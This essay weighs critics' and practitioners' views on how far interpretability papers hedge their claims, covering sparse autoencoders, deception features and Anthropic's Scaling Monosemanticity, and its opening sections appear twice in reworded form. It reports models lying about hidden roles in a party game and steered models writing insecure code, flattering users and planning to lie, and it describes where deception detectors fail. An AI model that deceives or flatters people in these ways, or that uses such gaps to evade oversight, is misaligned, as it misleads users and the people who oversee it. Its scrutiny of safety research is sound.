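# Do interpretability researchers hedge their claims enough? Critics and practitioners compared

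## What interpretability research claims and what its critics ask for

Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks. Engineers write the procedure that trains them, but training produces billions of numbers, and a person can learn almost nothing just by reading them. Interpretability researchers look for structure in those numbers. They work at universities, at AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and at start-ups such as Goodfire. Many of them justify the work by its value for AI safety, since a way to check what happened inside a model would be very useful if the model can give a false answer that looks sincere.

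Critics, several of them interpretability researchers, think the field overstates its results. Practitioners answer that their papers already discuss limitations at length. Both could be right, because researchers usually make several claims about a single result, and a caveat about one claim doesn't qualify the others.

### How a pattern of numbers becomes "deception"

In one example, a language model plays a party game with hidden roles, and its instructions make it the secret leader of the Fascist team. When the other players demand to know its side, it writes that it is a Liberal. For each piece of text the model processes, every neuron (a single unit of the network) produces a number called its activation. One layer of a mid-sized model produces a list, x, of several thousand activations for each piece.

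Searching for a deception neuron mostly fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. A standard example since 2017 is a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to cats, foxes and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks overlap concepts to store more of them than they have neurons. Each concept gets a direction, which is a particular mixture of neurons, and a space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has axes. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

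Researchers call such a pattern of activations a feature when they take it to stand for one concept. To find features they often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites x as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the April instalment of a series of informal research notes, gives the recipe. The SAE first computes a list of feature strengths, f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), where ReLU turns every negative number into zero. It then rebuilds the original as x̂ = W₂f + b₂. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

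‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

where dᵢ, a column of W₂, is the direction that belongs to feature i. The left-hand term punishes bad reconstruction and the right-hand term punishes the use of many features. In one run on a small four-layer model the dictionary held 131,072 features, of which about 33 were active at a typical position.

There are too many features (131,072) to name by hand, so a language model reads the passages that activate each feature most strongly and writes a short label for it, such as "deception and betrayal".

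A researcher who already knows what property to look for can take a more direct route and train a probe, a simple classifier that detects the property from the model's activations. To detect deception, for example, the researcher collects activations from honest and deceptive texts, fits a weight vector w, and flags any activation x for which w·x passes a threshold. Either method gives the researcher a direction d that can be used for steering. Steering means changing the activations while the model runs, for example by adding a multiple of d to x, to change what the model does.

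### Four claims in one sentence

"This feature represents deception" combines three claims, though it now sounds like a plain report of a finding. The claims are that a pattern exists, that the pattern means what its label says, and that it causes the behaviour. Most readers also take the statement to mean that knowing about the pattern makes a model safer.

The claim that a feature exists is the most modest of these, but even it needs support. In Anthropic's run, the reconstruction left a normalised error of about 0.16, and a model running on the rebuilt activations recovered about 90 per cent of the predictive performance that depends on them, so the dictionary missed something. The dictionary also isn't unique. The sparsity penalty is the same for one feature at strength 1 as for two identical features at strength 0.5, and a new training run may divide the same activations into different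 features. A careful researcher would also try the method on a null model, a case with nothing to find, such as an untrained network. A claim that a feature exists should carry the caveat that the feature is partly a product of the SAE used to find it.

Labels raise a different problem because they summarise the passages where a feature fires and tell us little about passages where it should fire but doesn't. Anthropic's team encountered this with its own features. The August 2024 instalment of its *Circuits Updates* describes how a "flower" feature might activate on a description of one kind of flower but not another. To measure the problem, the team had a language model write pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which involved a given concept, such as rotting food or "a person deceiving another person". The team then selected features that fired on one sentence of a pair and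 asked Claude to predict which sentence it was, using the feature's strongest examples. The team called interpretability "a nebulous concept" and said the test captures only one notion of it.

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested deception labels using the party game. All 38 models that played it lied about their role at least once. The researchers then examined public SAE features for one of Google's Gemma models. Features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive during most of the lies, and only one feature, labelled "secrecy in interactions", activated reliably. The inactive features may track text about deceit, such as passages in novels and news stories, and have little to do with the model's own false statements.

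To support a causal claim, a researcher has to intervene on the model. Anthropic's April 2024 note describes setting a feature's activation to zero or doubling it, measuring how much worse the model's predictions become, and comparing the result with the effect of control perturbations, including random ones. In results the team called preliminary, feature directions mattered more than chance would predict. That shows influence on the output in general, but to show that a deception feature causes lying, researchers have to steer it and count the lies. DeLeeuw and colleagues tried this on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 deception-related features. In a version of the game with teams of Snails and Slugs, the model kept calling itself a Snail when it was the chief Slug, whether they turned the features down or up. Turning down a feature for bananas, by contrast, did stop it mentioning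 bananas. The model could still have an internal representation of lying, because the feature labels may be wrong, as the researchers suggested, and a behaviour with several internal causes can continue when one is removed.

Companies now make statements of this kind in their official safety documents. In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that a feature "representing concealed or deceptive actions" fired while the model wrote part of an exploit. In the same chapter, Anthropic used random vectors as a control for steering and noted that, in two other cases, it had not tested whether the internal signs it found had any causal effect. So the company distinguishes what an internal sign means from what it causes, but it does this case by case in the body of a very long document.

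Even if a deception feature passed every test above, it would help with safety only if a company could use it to do something that easier methods, such as reading the transcript, could not do as well. In the party game, the transcript shows both the assigned role and the false answer, so no internal tool is necessary. The feature would be valuable where nobody knows the truth beforehand. More encouragingly, DeLeeuw and colleagues found that across 149 prompts about insider trading, the SAE activations taken together, ignoring labels, separated answers that made the illegal trade from refusals. But the features that separated them best had labels like "Securities market regulation" and "Trade execution code patterns", which could simply reflect the difference in subject matter between placing a trade and declining to. The researchers say the result does not yet give anyone a usable control.

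### What the critics want

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, criticized the field's habits in a twelve-part series of posts in 2023, writing as an engineer who wants tools that work. Others had made similar complaints before him. Zachary Lipton had written that researchers' motives for interpretability were varied and conflicting, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim had called in 2017 for a rigorous science of interpretability, and Tim Miller had observed that most work on explainable AI relied on its researchers' own intuition of what a good explanation is. Casper's posts amount to three demands.

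Casper wanted benchmarks that compare each new method with a baseline, a simpler method it must beat to be worth using. If a researcher makes a picture of what excites a neuron and it looks like a dog, Casper considers that a hypothesis. If the neuron then responds more to dog photographs than to others, the evidence is still weak. The evidence is stronger if deleting the neuron destroys the network's ability to recognise dogs and leaves everything else intact. Few papers provided evidence of that kind. Casper looked up every paper at NeurIPS 2021, the largest AI conference, with "interpretability" in its title, and judged that none of them tested its method in a way an engineer would find compelling. There were only four such papers, so this is more an illustration than a survey. His own group's benchmark is better evidence. The group planted twelve hidden triggers in an image classifier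 and checked whether nine interpretability methods helped people identify them in a multiple-choice test. Even the better methods failed more often than they succeeded.

Casper also wanted researchers to show that their work was useful, above all for safety. He argued that too much of it explained how small networks do easy things. One well-regarded paper from 2022 explained how the language model GPT-2 small fills in the last name in a sentence where Mary and John go to a shop and John gives milk to somebody. According to the paper, the network lists the names, drops any that occur twice and outputs the one left over. Casper tried a sentence in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie would like roller skates, and Bob then gives a pair to somebody. The rule gives Alice, but GPT-2 correctly answered Charlie, so the paper had explained something narrower than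 the ability it named.

And he wanted restraint in framing, by which I mean here what titles, abstracts and announcements lead a reader to expect.

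## What interpretability research claims and what its critics ask for

Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. A language model such as ChatGPT or Claude is a neural network. Engineers write the procedure that trains it, but nobody writes the billions of numbers that training produces, and reading them directly explains almost nothing. Interpretability researchers look for structure in those numbers. They work at universities, at AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and at start-ups such as Goodfire. Many justify the work by its value for AI safety. They argue that if a model can give a false answer that looks sincere, a way to check what happened inside it would be very useful.

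Critics, including several interpretability researchers, think the field overstates its results. Practitioners answer that they already state the limits of their work at length in their papers. Both could be right, because researchers usually make several claims about a single result, and a caveat on one doesn't qualify the others.

### How a pattern of numbers becomes "deception"

In one example, a language model plays a party game with hidden roles, and its instructions make it the secret leader of the Fascist team. When the other players demand to know its side, it writes that it is a Liberal. For each piece of text the model processes, every neuron (a single unit of the network) produces a number called its activation. One layer of a mid-sized model produces a list of several thousand activations for each piece of text, written here as x.

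Searching the list for a deception neuron mostly fails because many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several apparently unrelated things. A standard example since 2017 is a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to cats, foxes and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by letting the concepts overlap. Each concept gets a direction, meaning a particular mixture of neurons, and a space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has axes. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

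Researchers call such a pattern of activations a feature when they take it to stand for one concept. To find features they often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites x as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the April instalment of a series of informal research notes, gives the recipe. The SAE first computes a list of feature strengths, f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), where ReLU turns every negative number into zero. It then rebuilds the original as x̂ = W₂f + b₂. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

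‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

where dᵢ, a column of W₂, is the direction that belongs to feature i. The left-hand term punishes bad reconstruction and the right-hand term punishes the use of many features. In one run on a small four-layer model the dictionary held 131,072 features, of which about 33 were active at a typical position.

People cannot label 131,072 features by hand, so a language model reads the passages that activate each feature most strongly and writes a short label for it, such as "deception and betrayal".

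A researcher who already knows what to look for can take a more direct route and train a probe, a simple classifier that learns to detect a given property from activations. To detect deception, for example, the researcher collects activations from honest and deceptive texts, fits a weight vector w, and flags any case where w·x passes a threshold. Either method gives the researcher a direction to use for steering, which means changing the activations while the model runs (for example, by adding a multiple of d to x) to change what it does.

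### Four claims in one sentence

The sentence "This feature represents deception" combines three claims, though it now sounds like a plain report of a finding: that a pattern exists, that the pattern means what its label says, and that it causes the behaviour. Most readers also take it to mean that knowing about the pattern makes a model safer.

The claim that a feature exists is the most modest of these, and even it needs support. In Anthropic's run, the reconstruction left a normalised error of about 0.16. When the model ran on the rebuilt activations, it recovered about 90 per cent of the predictive performance it would lose if the original activations were removed, so the dictionary missed something. The dictionary also isn't unique. The penalty is the same for one feature at strength 1 as for two identical features at strength 0.5, and a new training run may divide the same activations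 differently. A careful researcher would also try the method on a null model, a case with nothing to find, such as an untrained network. A claim that a feature exists should carry the caveat that the feature is partly a product of the SAE used to find it.

Another problem is that a feature's label summarises the passages where the feature fires, so it is a poor guide to passages where the feature should fire but doesn't. Anthropic's team found this problem in its own features, and the August 2024 instalment of its *Circuits Updates* describes how a "flower" feature might activate on a description of one kind of flower but not another. To measure the problem, the team had a language model write pairs of nearly identical sentences in which only one sentence involved a given concept, such as rotting food or "a person deceiving another person". For features that fired on one sentence of a pair,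 the team showed Claude the feature's strongest examples and asked it to predict which sentence that was. The team called interpretability "a nebulous concept" and said the test captures a single notion of it.

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether features labelled as deception activate when a model lies. It had 38 models play a party game, and every one lied about its role at least once. In one of Google's Gemma models, public sparse autoencoder (SAE) features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not activate during most of the lies. Only one feature, labelled "secrecy in interactions", activated reliably. Perhaps the inactive features track text about deceit, such as novels and news stories, and have little to do with the model's own false statements.

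A researcher has to intervene on the model to support a causal claim. Anthropic's April 2024 note describes one method, in which researchers set a feature's activation to zero or double it, measure how much worse the model's predictions become, and compare the damage with that from control perturbations, including random ones. In results the team called preliminary, feature directions mattered more than chance would predict. This method shows that features influence the output in general. Showing that a deception feature causes lying requires steering that feature and measuring how often the model lies. DeLeeuw and colleagues tried this on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 deception-related features. In a version of the game with teams of Snails and Slugs, the model kept calling itself a Snail when it was the chief Slug, whether they turned the features down or up. Steering a feature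 for bananas, by contrast, did stop it mentioning bananas. The failure doesn't prove that the model has no internal representation of lying. The labels may be wrong, as the researchers themselves suggested, and a behaviour with several internal causes can continue when one is removed.

Companies now make statements of this kind in official safety documents. In its April 2026 report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that a feature "representing concealed or deceptive actions" fired while the model wrote part of an exploit. In the same chapter, Anthropic used random vectors as a control for steering and, for a separate set of cases, said it had not tested whether the internal signs it found had any causal effect. Anthropic therefore distinguishes what a signal means from what it causes, case by case, in the body of a very long document.

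Even a deception feature that passed every test above would help with safety only if a company could use it to do something it could not do as well by simpler means, such as reading the transcript. In the party game, the transcript shows both the assigned role and the false answer, so nobody needs an internal tool. Such a tool would be valuable where nobody knows the truth beforehand. DeLeeuw and colleagues had one more encouraging result. Across 149 prompts about insider trading, the full set of SAE activations, ignoring labels, separated answers that made the illegal trade from refusals. But the features that separated them best had labels like "Securities market regulation" and "Trade execution code patterns", so they may simply reflect the difference in subject matter between placing a trade and declining to. The researchers concede that the result does not yet give anyone a usable control.

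### What the critics want

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, criticized the field's habits in a twelve-part series of posts in 2023, written from the standpoint of an engineer who wants tools that work. Others had raised such complaints before him. Zachary Lipton had found that researchers' motives for interpretability were diverse and conflicting, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim had called for a rigorous science of interpretability in 2017, and Tim Miller had observed that most work on explainable AI relied on researchers' own intuition of what makes a good explanation. Casper's posts amount to three demands.

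Casper wanted benchmarks with baselines, which are simpler methods that a new method must beat to be worth using. Suppose a researcher generates a picture of what activates a neuron, and it looks like a dog. Casper treats the idea that the neuron detects dogs as a hypothesis. If the neuron responds more to photographs of dogs than to other photographs, the evidence is still weak. It is stronger if deleting the neuron stops the network from recognising dogs but affects nothing else. Few papers tested their claims that thoroughly. Casper looked up every paper with "interpretability" in its title at NeurIPS 2021, the largest AI conference, and judged that none tested its method in a way an engineer would find compelling. There were only four, so this is more an illustration than a survey. His own group's benchmark provides better evidence. The group planted twelve hidden triggers in image classifiers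 and used a multiple-choice test to check whether nine interpretability methods helped people identify them. Even with the better methods, people averaged less than 50 per cent.

Casper also wanted researchers to show that their work was useful, above all for safety. He argued that too much of it explained how networks do easy things. A 2022 paper explained how the language model GPT-2 small fills in the last name in a sentence where Mary and John go to a shop and John gives milk to somebody. According to the paper, the network lists the names, drops any that occur twice and outputs the one left over. Casper tried a sentence in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie would like roller skates, and Bob then gives a pair to somebody. The rule yields Alice, but GPT-2 correctly answered Charlie, so the paper had explained something narrower than the ability it named.

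Casper's remaining demand was that titles, abstracts, summaries and announcements not lead readers to expect too much. He complained that papers opened with their clearest pictures, while a random draw from similar networks gave much murkier ones, and he admitted to choosing flattering first figures himself. He accepted exploratory work if researchers described it as exploratory, and he told the podcast AXRP (2023) that he favoured a mix of engineering and basic science. He objected to loose standards of evidence in work that researchers promote as protecting real people. Even in 2023, missing caveats were not his main complaint, since he noted some in the very papers he was criticising. One acknowledged that its kind of explanation can fail to generalise, and another described some of its own evidence as weak.

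Casper applied the same standards to a major Anthropic paper in May 2024. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) went further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, attacking the aim of reverse-engineering AI systems itself.

### What practitioners answer

Anthropic opens its April and August 2024 notes by asking readers to treat the results like "those of a colleague sharing some thoughts" at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper". It repeats the request in *Circuits Updates August 2024* (2024), the notice on its main website, so in this case the caveat also appeared outside the research site. The June instalment, *Circuits Updates* (2026), still includes it.

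The team also hedges beyond its standard opening. In the April 2024 note, the team's Tom Henighan compared superposition with caloric theory, the discarded idea that heat is a substance that flows between bodies. He expected the field's first theories to be wrong and thought experiments might well disprove superposition. He defended using it anyway, because Sadi Carnot had worked out the principles of the heat engine from caloric theory. The June 2026 note reports a result that counts against its own proposal, an SAE that works on the average of a whole conversational turn. A language model acting as judge picked the right turn out of ten 74 per cent of the time using the new features and 95 per cent using ordinary ones, though it usually rated the new features better as a full description.

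Yet the same note calls SAEs "a valuable tool for characterizing important safety behaviors". Both comparisons are between one SAE and another, so a critic could accept the disclaimer and still ask how a simpler method would have performed.

Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn, who research interpretability at Anthropic, have argued that a field still working out its goals needs room to explore without fixed metrics. Christopher Potts, an interpretability researcher at Stanford, sympathizes but thinks that without shared tests, influential groups get attention whatever they produce, while outsiders struggle to be heard.

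In 2026, Potts wrote in the notes to his comic song about the field's feuds that interpretability researchers do more hand-wringing than those in any other field of AI, over their methods, beliefs and minor setbacks. He contrasted them with researchers in post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, who he said simply carried on after hearing that some of their breakthroughs came from contaminated data. This is one insider's impression, and nobody has measured whether it is true. Researchers can also doubt their methods while expressing large hopes for the field in public. Potts himself had judged in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that the field had not come close to making AI safer.

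### Where a caveat can get lost

A paper has a title, an abstract, a body and usually a limitations section. The public also learns about the result from the company's post, posts by its staff, press coverage and commentary, and eventually policy documents. Few people read all of these, and someone who reads a headline seldom reaches the limitations section.

The strength of the claims varies within the paper on the deception experiment. Its title ends "LLMs Strategically Lie and Our Current Safety Tools Are Blind", while its abstract describes "preliminary findings". A figure caption gives between 2 and 30 trials per model, too few for meaningful error bars. The paper is critical of interpretability tools, so bold framing is not confined to one side of the debate. Outside the research literature, the blog Astral Codex Ten introduces the field to its readers as the science of "reading an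 AI's mind". Hendrycks and Hiscott observe that policymakers and the public tend to assume interpretability would be a good thing, which makes them less likely to ask the questions critics ask.

Critics and practitioners may disagree about the wording of papers, their framing, or their implied safety relevance. If researchers write that a feature "represents deception" when the evidence supports only "fires on passages about deception", the problem is wording, and an editor can fix it. If the body is careful but the title says that researchers can now see a model lie, the problem is framing. Implied safety relevance is the value for AI safety that readers infer from how researchers present a result, whether or not anyone has shown that value. It can mislead even when the title and every sentence are accurate. For example, a company known for its safety work might truthfully report a deception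 feature, and readers might conclude that the company could catch a deceptive model. More caveats about sample size or reconstruction error would not address that inference. Someone would have to test the feature against simpler methods, on cases where the testers do not already know which answers are lies.

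## Anthropic's 2024 paper on features in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported features for deception, power-seeking and biological weapons inside Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic was then selling. They had not measured how well any of these features detects lies, and they said they had not shown any feature to be useful for safety. Casper, posting as scasper (2024), reviewed the paper in *EIS XIII* on 21 May, the day it came out. He called its experiments brilliant but wondered whether safety-washing explained the team's agenda better than practical safety work did. Safety-washing means presenting work as safety work to gain more reputation than its demonstrated safety value warrants.

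A monosemantic feature responds to one thing, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several. In October 2023, the same team had extracted monosemantic features from a small one-layer language model. When it announced that paper, *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic wrote that the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was "engineering rather than science". The 2024 paper answered a possible objection, that a one-layer model is nothing like a commercial one and the method might fail or become too expensive on larger models.

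### Three dictionaries

The team trained three SAEs on Sonnet's activations, using the recipe from its April 2024 note. They had 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features, and the paper calls them 1M, 4M and 34M. All three used activations from a single point halfway through the model, in the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output). The team expected to find abstract concepts there, and working with the residual stream also took less compute than the alternative.

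Training an SAE this large takes a lot of computing power, so the team first trained many smaller ones. The training loss (reconstruction error plus the penalty for using many features) fell smoothly as computing power grew, and the team used this trend to decide how long to train the largest SAE. The team had no gold-standard way to judge a dictionary's quality, so it used the loss as a proxy.

On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token (a word or piece of a word). The reconstructed activations explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the originals, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained. About 2 per cent of features in the smallest SAE and 65 per cent in the largest were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. The largest, which had 34 million features, therefore had only about 12 million working ones.

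Even that many features did not cover everything in the model. Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but the team found features for only about 60 per cent of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it came up in the training text. The team estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion working features to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. It thought its own features were probably orders of magnitude short of a full set, and that finding a full set with current methods would take much more computing power than training Sonnet had.

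The dictionaries also differed from one another. A "San Francisco" feature in the smallest became two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, notes by a researcher who had also trained SAEs, finds counterparts in the 34M dictionary for seven of the 22 safety-related features that the paper's appendix lists from the 1M one. The true number may be higher, because all seven matches come from the appendix, which lists only a selection of features. Still, anyone looking for a single deception feature would want to know whether another training run would find it again.

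### Naming a feature and checking the name

Claude wrote most of the features' short descriptions. For four features with obvious meanings, such as the Golden Gate Bridge and brain science, the team checked whether the concept is present when the feature fires (specificity) and whether forcing the feature on changes the model's behaviour to match.

To test specificity, the team had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 activations of each feature from 0 (the feature has nothing to do with the text) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations scored very well, and nearly all of the Golden Gate Bridge feature's strongest activations were on references to the bridge. Weak activations scored lower, and some of the bridge feature's were on other San Francisco landmarks. The team was not too worried, because the strongest activations have the most effect on the model.

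Weak activations matter a great deal when a feature is used as an alarm. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates from the paper's graph that fewer than 10 per cent of the bridge feature's activations are strong enough to justify its name. A typical passage that activates the feature has nothing to do with the bridge. This isn't a problem for steering, which pushes a feature far above its normal range. But a system that shut down whenever the "code error" feature fired would repeatedly shut down when there was no error, and raising the threshold would make it miss some real errors.

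Aaron Scher, commenting under Casper's review, found the opposite problem. One feature represented advanced AI becoming uncontrollable, yet a line about machines programmed to destroy all technology but their own was among its weakest activations. Scher said he had cherry-picked the example, but if it is typical, no activation threshold would be safe.

Scher worries about sensitivity, whether a feature fires every time its concept comes up, and the team admitted that it had struggled to measure this. As a basic check, it gave Sonnet the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature was the most active each time. The result is impressive, but it covers only one feature, and that feature represents a famous bridge.

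The paper does include a test on randomly chosen features and neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation for each of 100 features and 100 neurons, then used the explanations to predict activations on new text. The features were clearly easier to explain. This is decent support for the claim that SAE features are more interpretable than neurons, although neurons are a weak baseline, since SAEs were built because neurons are hard to interpret.

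### Turning features up and down

The team steered Sonnet by splitting its activations at every token into the part the SAE could rebuild and the part it could not. They fixed one feature at a chosen strength in the first part, added the second part back unchanged, and ran the rest of the model. They measured strength in multiples of the feature's highest activation in the training data, and mostly tried values between −10 and 10. Interesting effects usually required values outside the feature's natural range. At around 100 times the maximum, Sonnet typically repeated the same token endlessly.

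When researchers set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, Sonnet identified itself as the bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version steered this way, called "Golden Gate Claude," which is what many people remember of the research.

The code-error feature is better evidence. It fired on a misspelt variable name, "rihgt", in a short Python program, and on similar bugs in two other programming languages, so it was not specific to Python. Nor was it a general typo feature, since it did not fire on the same misspelling in an English sentence but did fire on division by zero, where nothing is misspelt. In steering experiments, when the team turned the feature up on correct code, Sonnet invented an error message. When they turned it down on the faulty program, Sonnet gave the output that the program would have produced without the bug, and in one set-up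 it rewrote the code correctly. The team said that the rewriting depended on details of the prompt, and that other features probably represent other kinds of error.

This is close to what Casper asked for in 2023. The team stated a hypothesis, tried to disprove it in several ways, and then intervened. It did so in detail for a handful of features out of millions.

### The features called safety-relevant

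The paper calls a feature safety-relevant if it is plausibly connected to a way AI systems could do harm. In most of the demonstrations, the team turns a feature up and Sonnet misbehaves. A feature for insecure code, set to five times its maximum, made Sonnet write a program with a classic memory bug. A feature for sycophantic praise made Sonnet extravagantly praise a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses". A feature for secrecy made Sonnet plan in its scratchpad to lie to the user.

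The paper presents one experiment as a case study in detecting and correcting deception. The team told Sonnet to forget a word, and Sonnet replied that it had, which a model of this type cannot do. Just before the reply, a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. When the team set that feature to twice its maximum activation, Sonnet gave the word and explained that it could not really forget. Turning up a feature for openness and honesty also produced a true answer. But the experiment used only one prompt, and the team already knew that the original answer was false. They did not measure how often the conflict feature is active when a model is honest, or inactive when it lies. DeLeeuw and colleagues later steered more than 100 deception-related features in a different model, and it kept lying, so a single success is weak evidence that steering can correct deception in general.

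The name of one feature is also overstated. The paper's introduction lists "treacherous turns" among its finds. In AI safety, a treacherous turn is when an AI cooperates while it is weak and betrays its makers once it is strong. The sample passages for the feature concern a bait-and-switch in a company takeover, online platforms that bring in advertisements once they are dominant, and a prosecutor who need not keep a promise. The paper's appendix fairly describes the same feature as people exposing their true goals after a triggering event. A reader who knows the term "treacherous turn" will picture something much more alarming than these passages.

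In an appendix, the team made a small comparison between feature steering and a simpler method, using seven cases chosen because feature steering had worked in them. The simpler method subtracted the model's activations on one or two counterexamples from its activations on one or two examples of the concept, then steered with the difference. It worked about as well in two cases and failed in five. But the choice of cases favored features, and one or two examples is very little for the other method to learn from. The team writes that other methods might do as well or better with more examples, and leaves a rigorous comparison to future work.

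### Where the paper put its caveats

The paper lists six key results above the main text. The first is "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models." Others are that the features are highly abstract, that they can be used to steer large models, and that some relate to a broad range of safety concerns. None of the six mentions a limitation.

Immediately before the list, the team cautions against reading too much into the existence of safety-relevant features, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. It repeats the caution in at least four more places. In the section on those features, it states plainly that the work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety".

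The caveat on the first key result is much harder to find, because it appears near the end, in the limitations section, under the heading "Inability to Evaluate". The SAE's training rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity as proxies for interpretability, which nobody knows how to measure. The team could therefore study in great detail how to improve the training score, but "it's unclear that they're really getting at the fundamental thing we care about". This is a large admission because it concerns how well millions of features explain the model, and a reader who stopped after the key results would miss it.

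The 2024 web version had no abstract. Templeton and colleagues added one when they posted the paper to a preprint server in May 2026. They ended it by saying that the set of features is incomplete and that they lack rigorous ways to evaluate whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations. So there was room for these caveats at the top of the paper, though they appeared there two years after the headlines.

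### Ten predictions and a score of −0.74

On 5 May 2024, sixteen days before the paper, Casper published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would do. The Manifold forecasting question *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* lists them with their probabilities. Casper later judged that only the first three had come true.

| What the paper would do | Probability | Happened? | Points |
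|---|---|---|---|
| Have people look at what activates features and judge whether it makes sense | 99% | Yes | +0.01 |
| Steer with features picked because they looked interpretable | 95% | Yes | +0.05 |
| Give a cherry-picked proof of concept for a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | +0.20 |
| Fine-tune a model through its SAE and beat standard cheap methods | 20% | No | −0.20 |
| Show that running a model through its SAE removes abilities absent from the SAE's training data | 20% | No | −0.20 |
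| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data | 25% | No | −0.25 |
| Find and fix a new flaw that was not in that data | 5% | No | −0.05 |
| Detect unusual inputs from high reconstruction error | 15% | No | −0.15 |
| Train the model against attacks made through SAE features | 10% | No | −0.10 |
| Make arbitrary edits to the model, not chosen by looking at features first | 5% | No | −0.05 |

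Casper's rule gives the paper 1 − p points for doing something he had assigned probability p, and −p points for not doing it. Results he strongly expected therefore barely change the score. Every item subtracts its p and each success adds 1, so the total is the number of successes minus the sum of the probabilities. The probabilities add up to 3.74, which is how many successes Casper expected on average. The paper achieved three, so it scored −0.74.

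The score grades the paper, not Casper's forecasting, which was good, since everything he thought likely happened and nothing he thought unlikely did. The score is only mildly disappointing. If the ten items were independent, Casper's own probabilities implied about a one-in-three chance that none of the seven unlikely ones would happen. They probably weren't independent, because a team that ran one practical test would be more likely to run another, and this makes it even more likely that none of the seven would happen. The score also gives no credit for making the method work on a commercial model, which was the purpose of the paper.

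The difference between the third and fourth items matters more than the total. Casper had written beforehand that researchers had already done things like the first three, and that none of those results would show that SAEs could compete with other techniques. For several of the remaining items, he named the technique SAEs should be compared with. For example, fixing a harmful behaviour would count as useful only if it worked about as well as screening the training data. On Casper's reading, the paper did what earlier interpretability papers had done, but on a far bigger model.

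The Manifold question was whether, within a year, researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten items on the list, on a model roughly as good as Sonnet. It resolved to No in June 2025. That result is weak evidence, because eight was a very high threshold given that the list's author expected fewer than four, and because the question's creator simply presumed the answer was No and waited for objections.

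### The charges and the replies

Casper's main charge was that the paper relied on cherry-picked examples and "streetlight" demonstrations, which look for results where they are easiest to find. This is fair for the steering experiments, and the paper concedes as much about itself in places. It warns that its four showcase features are not representative. It also traces how Sonnet works out the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, using features for Bryant, California and the Los Angeles Lakers, but calls this example somewhat cherry-picked because other prompts gave less interesting results. The charge does not apply to the comparison of random features with random neurons.

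Zack M. Davis asked in the comments whether steering already counted as a practical task. Casper answered that it met his third prediction but not the harder ones. He said a convincing experiment would take a list of edits drawn up by somebody else, use SAEs to make them, and compare the results with fine-tuning and the many other ways of changing what a model does. He granted that a fair comparison would be awkward, since an SAE needs a huge amount of computing power before the first edit, but he did not think this excused leaving it out. Scher suggested a simpler test, turning the sycophancy features up or down to see whether the model's score on a sycophancy benchmark changed. Scher had noticed the appendix with the seven cases and called it a brief interlude. Google DeepMind later ran comparisons of the kind Casper wanted.

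Chris Leong made the best case for the paper. He argued that it was an open question whether SAEs would work on large models. Outsiders could run many of the tests Casper wanted, but not the scaling experiment, because only Anthropic had Claude and the means to train SAEs on it. Leong also thought a few eye-catching results were good for a young field. This seems right as a defence of doing the experiment, but it doesn't do much to defend the headlines. Leong softened his objection after reading Casper's summary, and said he would side with Casper if Anthropic made no significant progress on robustness tests within a year.

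Ryan Greenblatt, whom Casper had thanked for useful points, thought the work was useful but the excitement about it on Twitter was out of proportion. He believed that others systematically overrated the team's papers and that the team could do something about it. He was especially uneasy about hype in interpretability because one of the field's aims is to test for subtle and dangerous failures, and people who overrate such a test will trust it when they shouldn't.

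Casper complained that the paper left out earlier work on interpretability illusions, in which a feature's strongest examples suggest a meaning that doesn't hold up elsewhere. He thought the team's method was prone to them. He also complained that Anthropic did not take part in peer review, which might have caught the omission. The acknowledgements list five people who reviewed the draft, one of whom also gets special thanks for the communications team's work on the paper, but none of them was an anonymous referee with the power to reject it.

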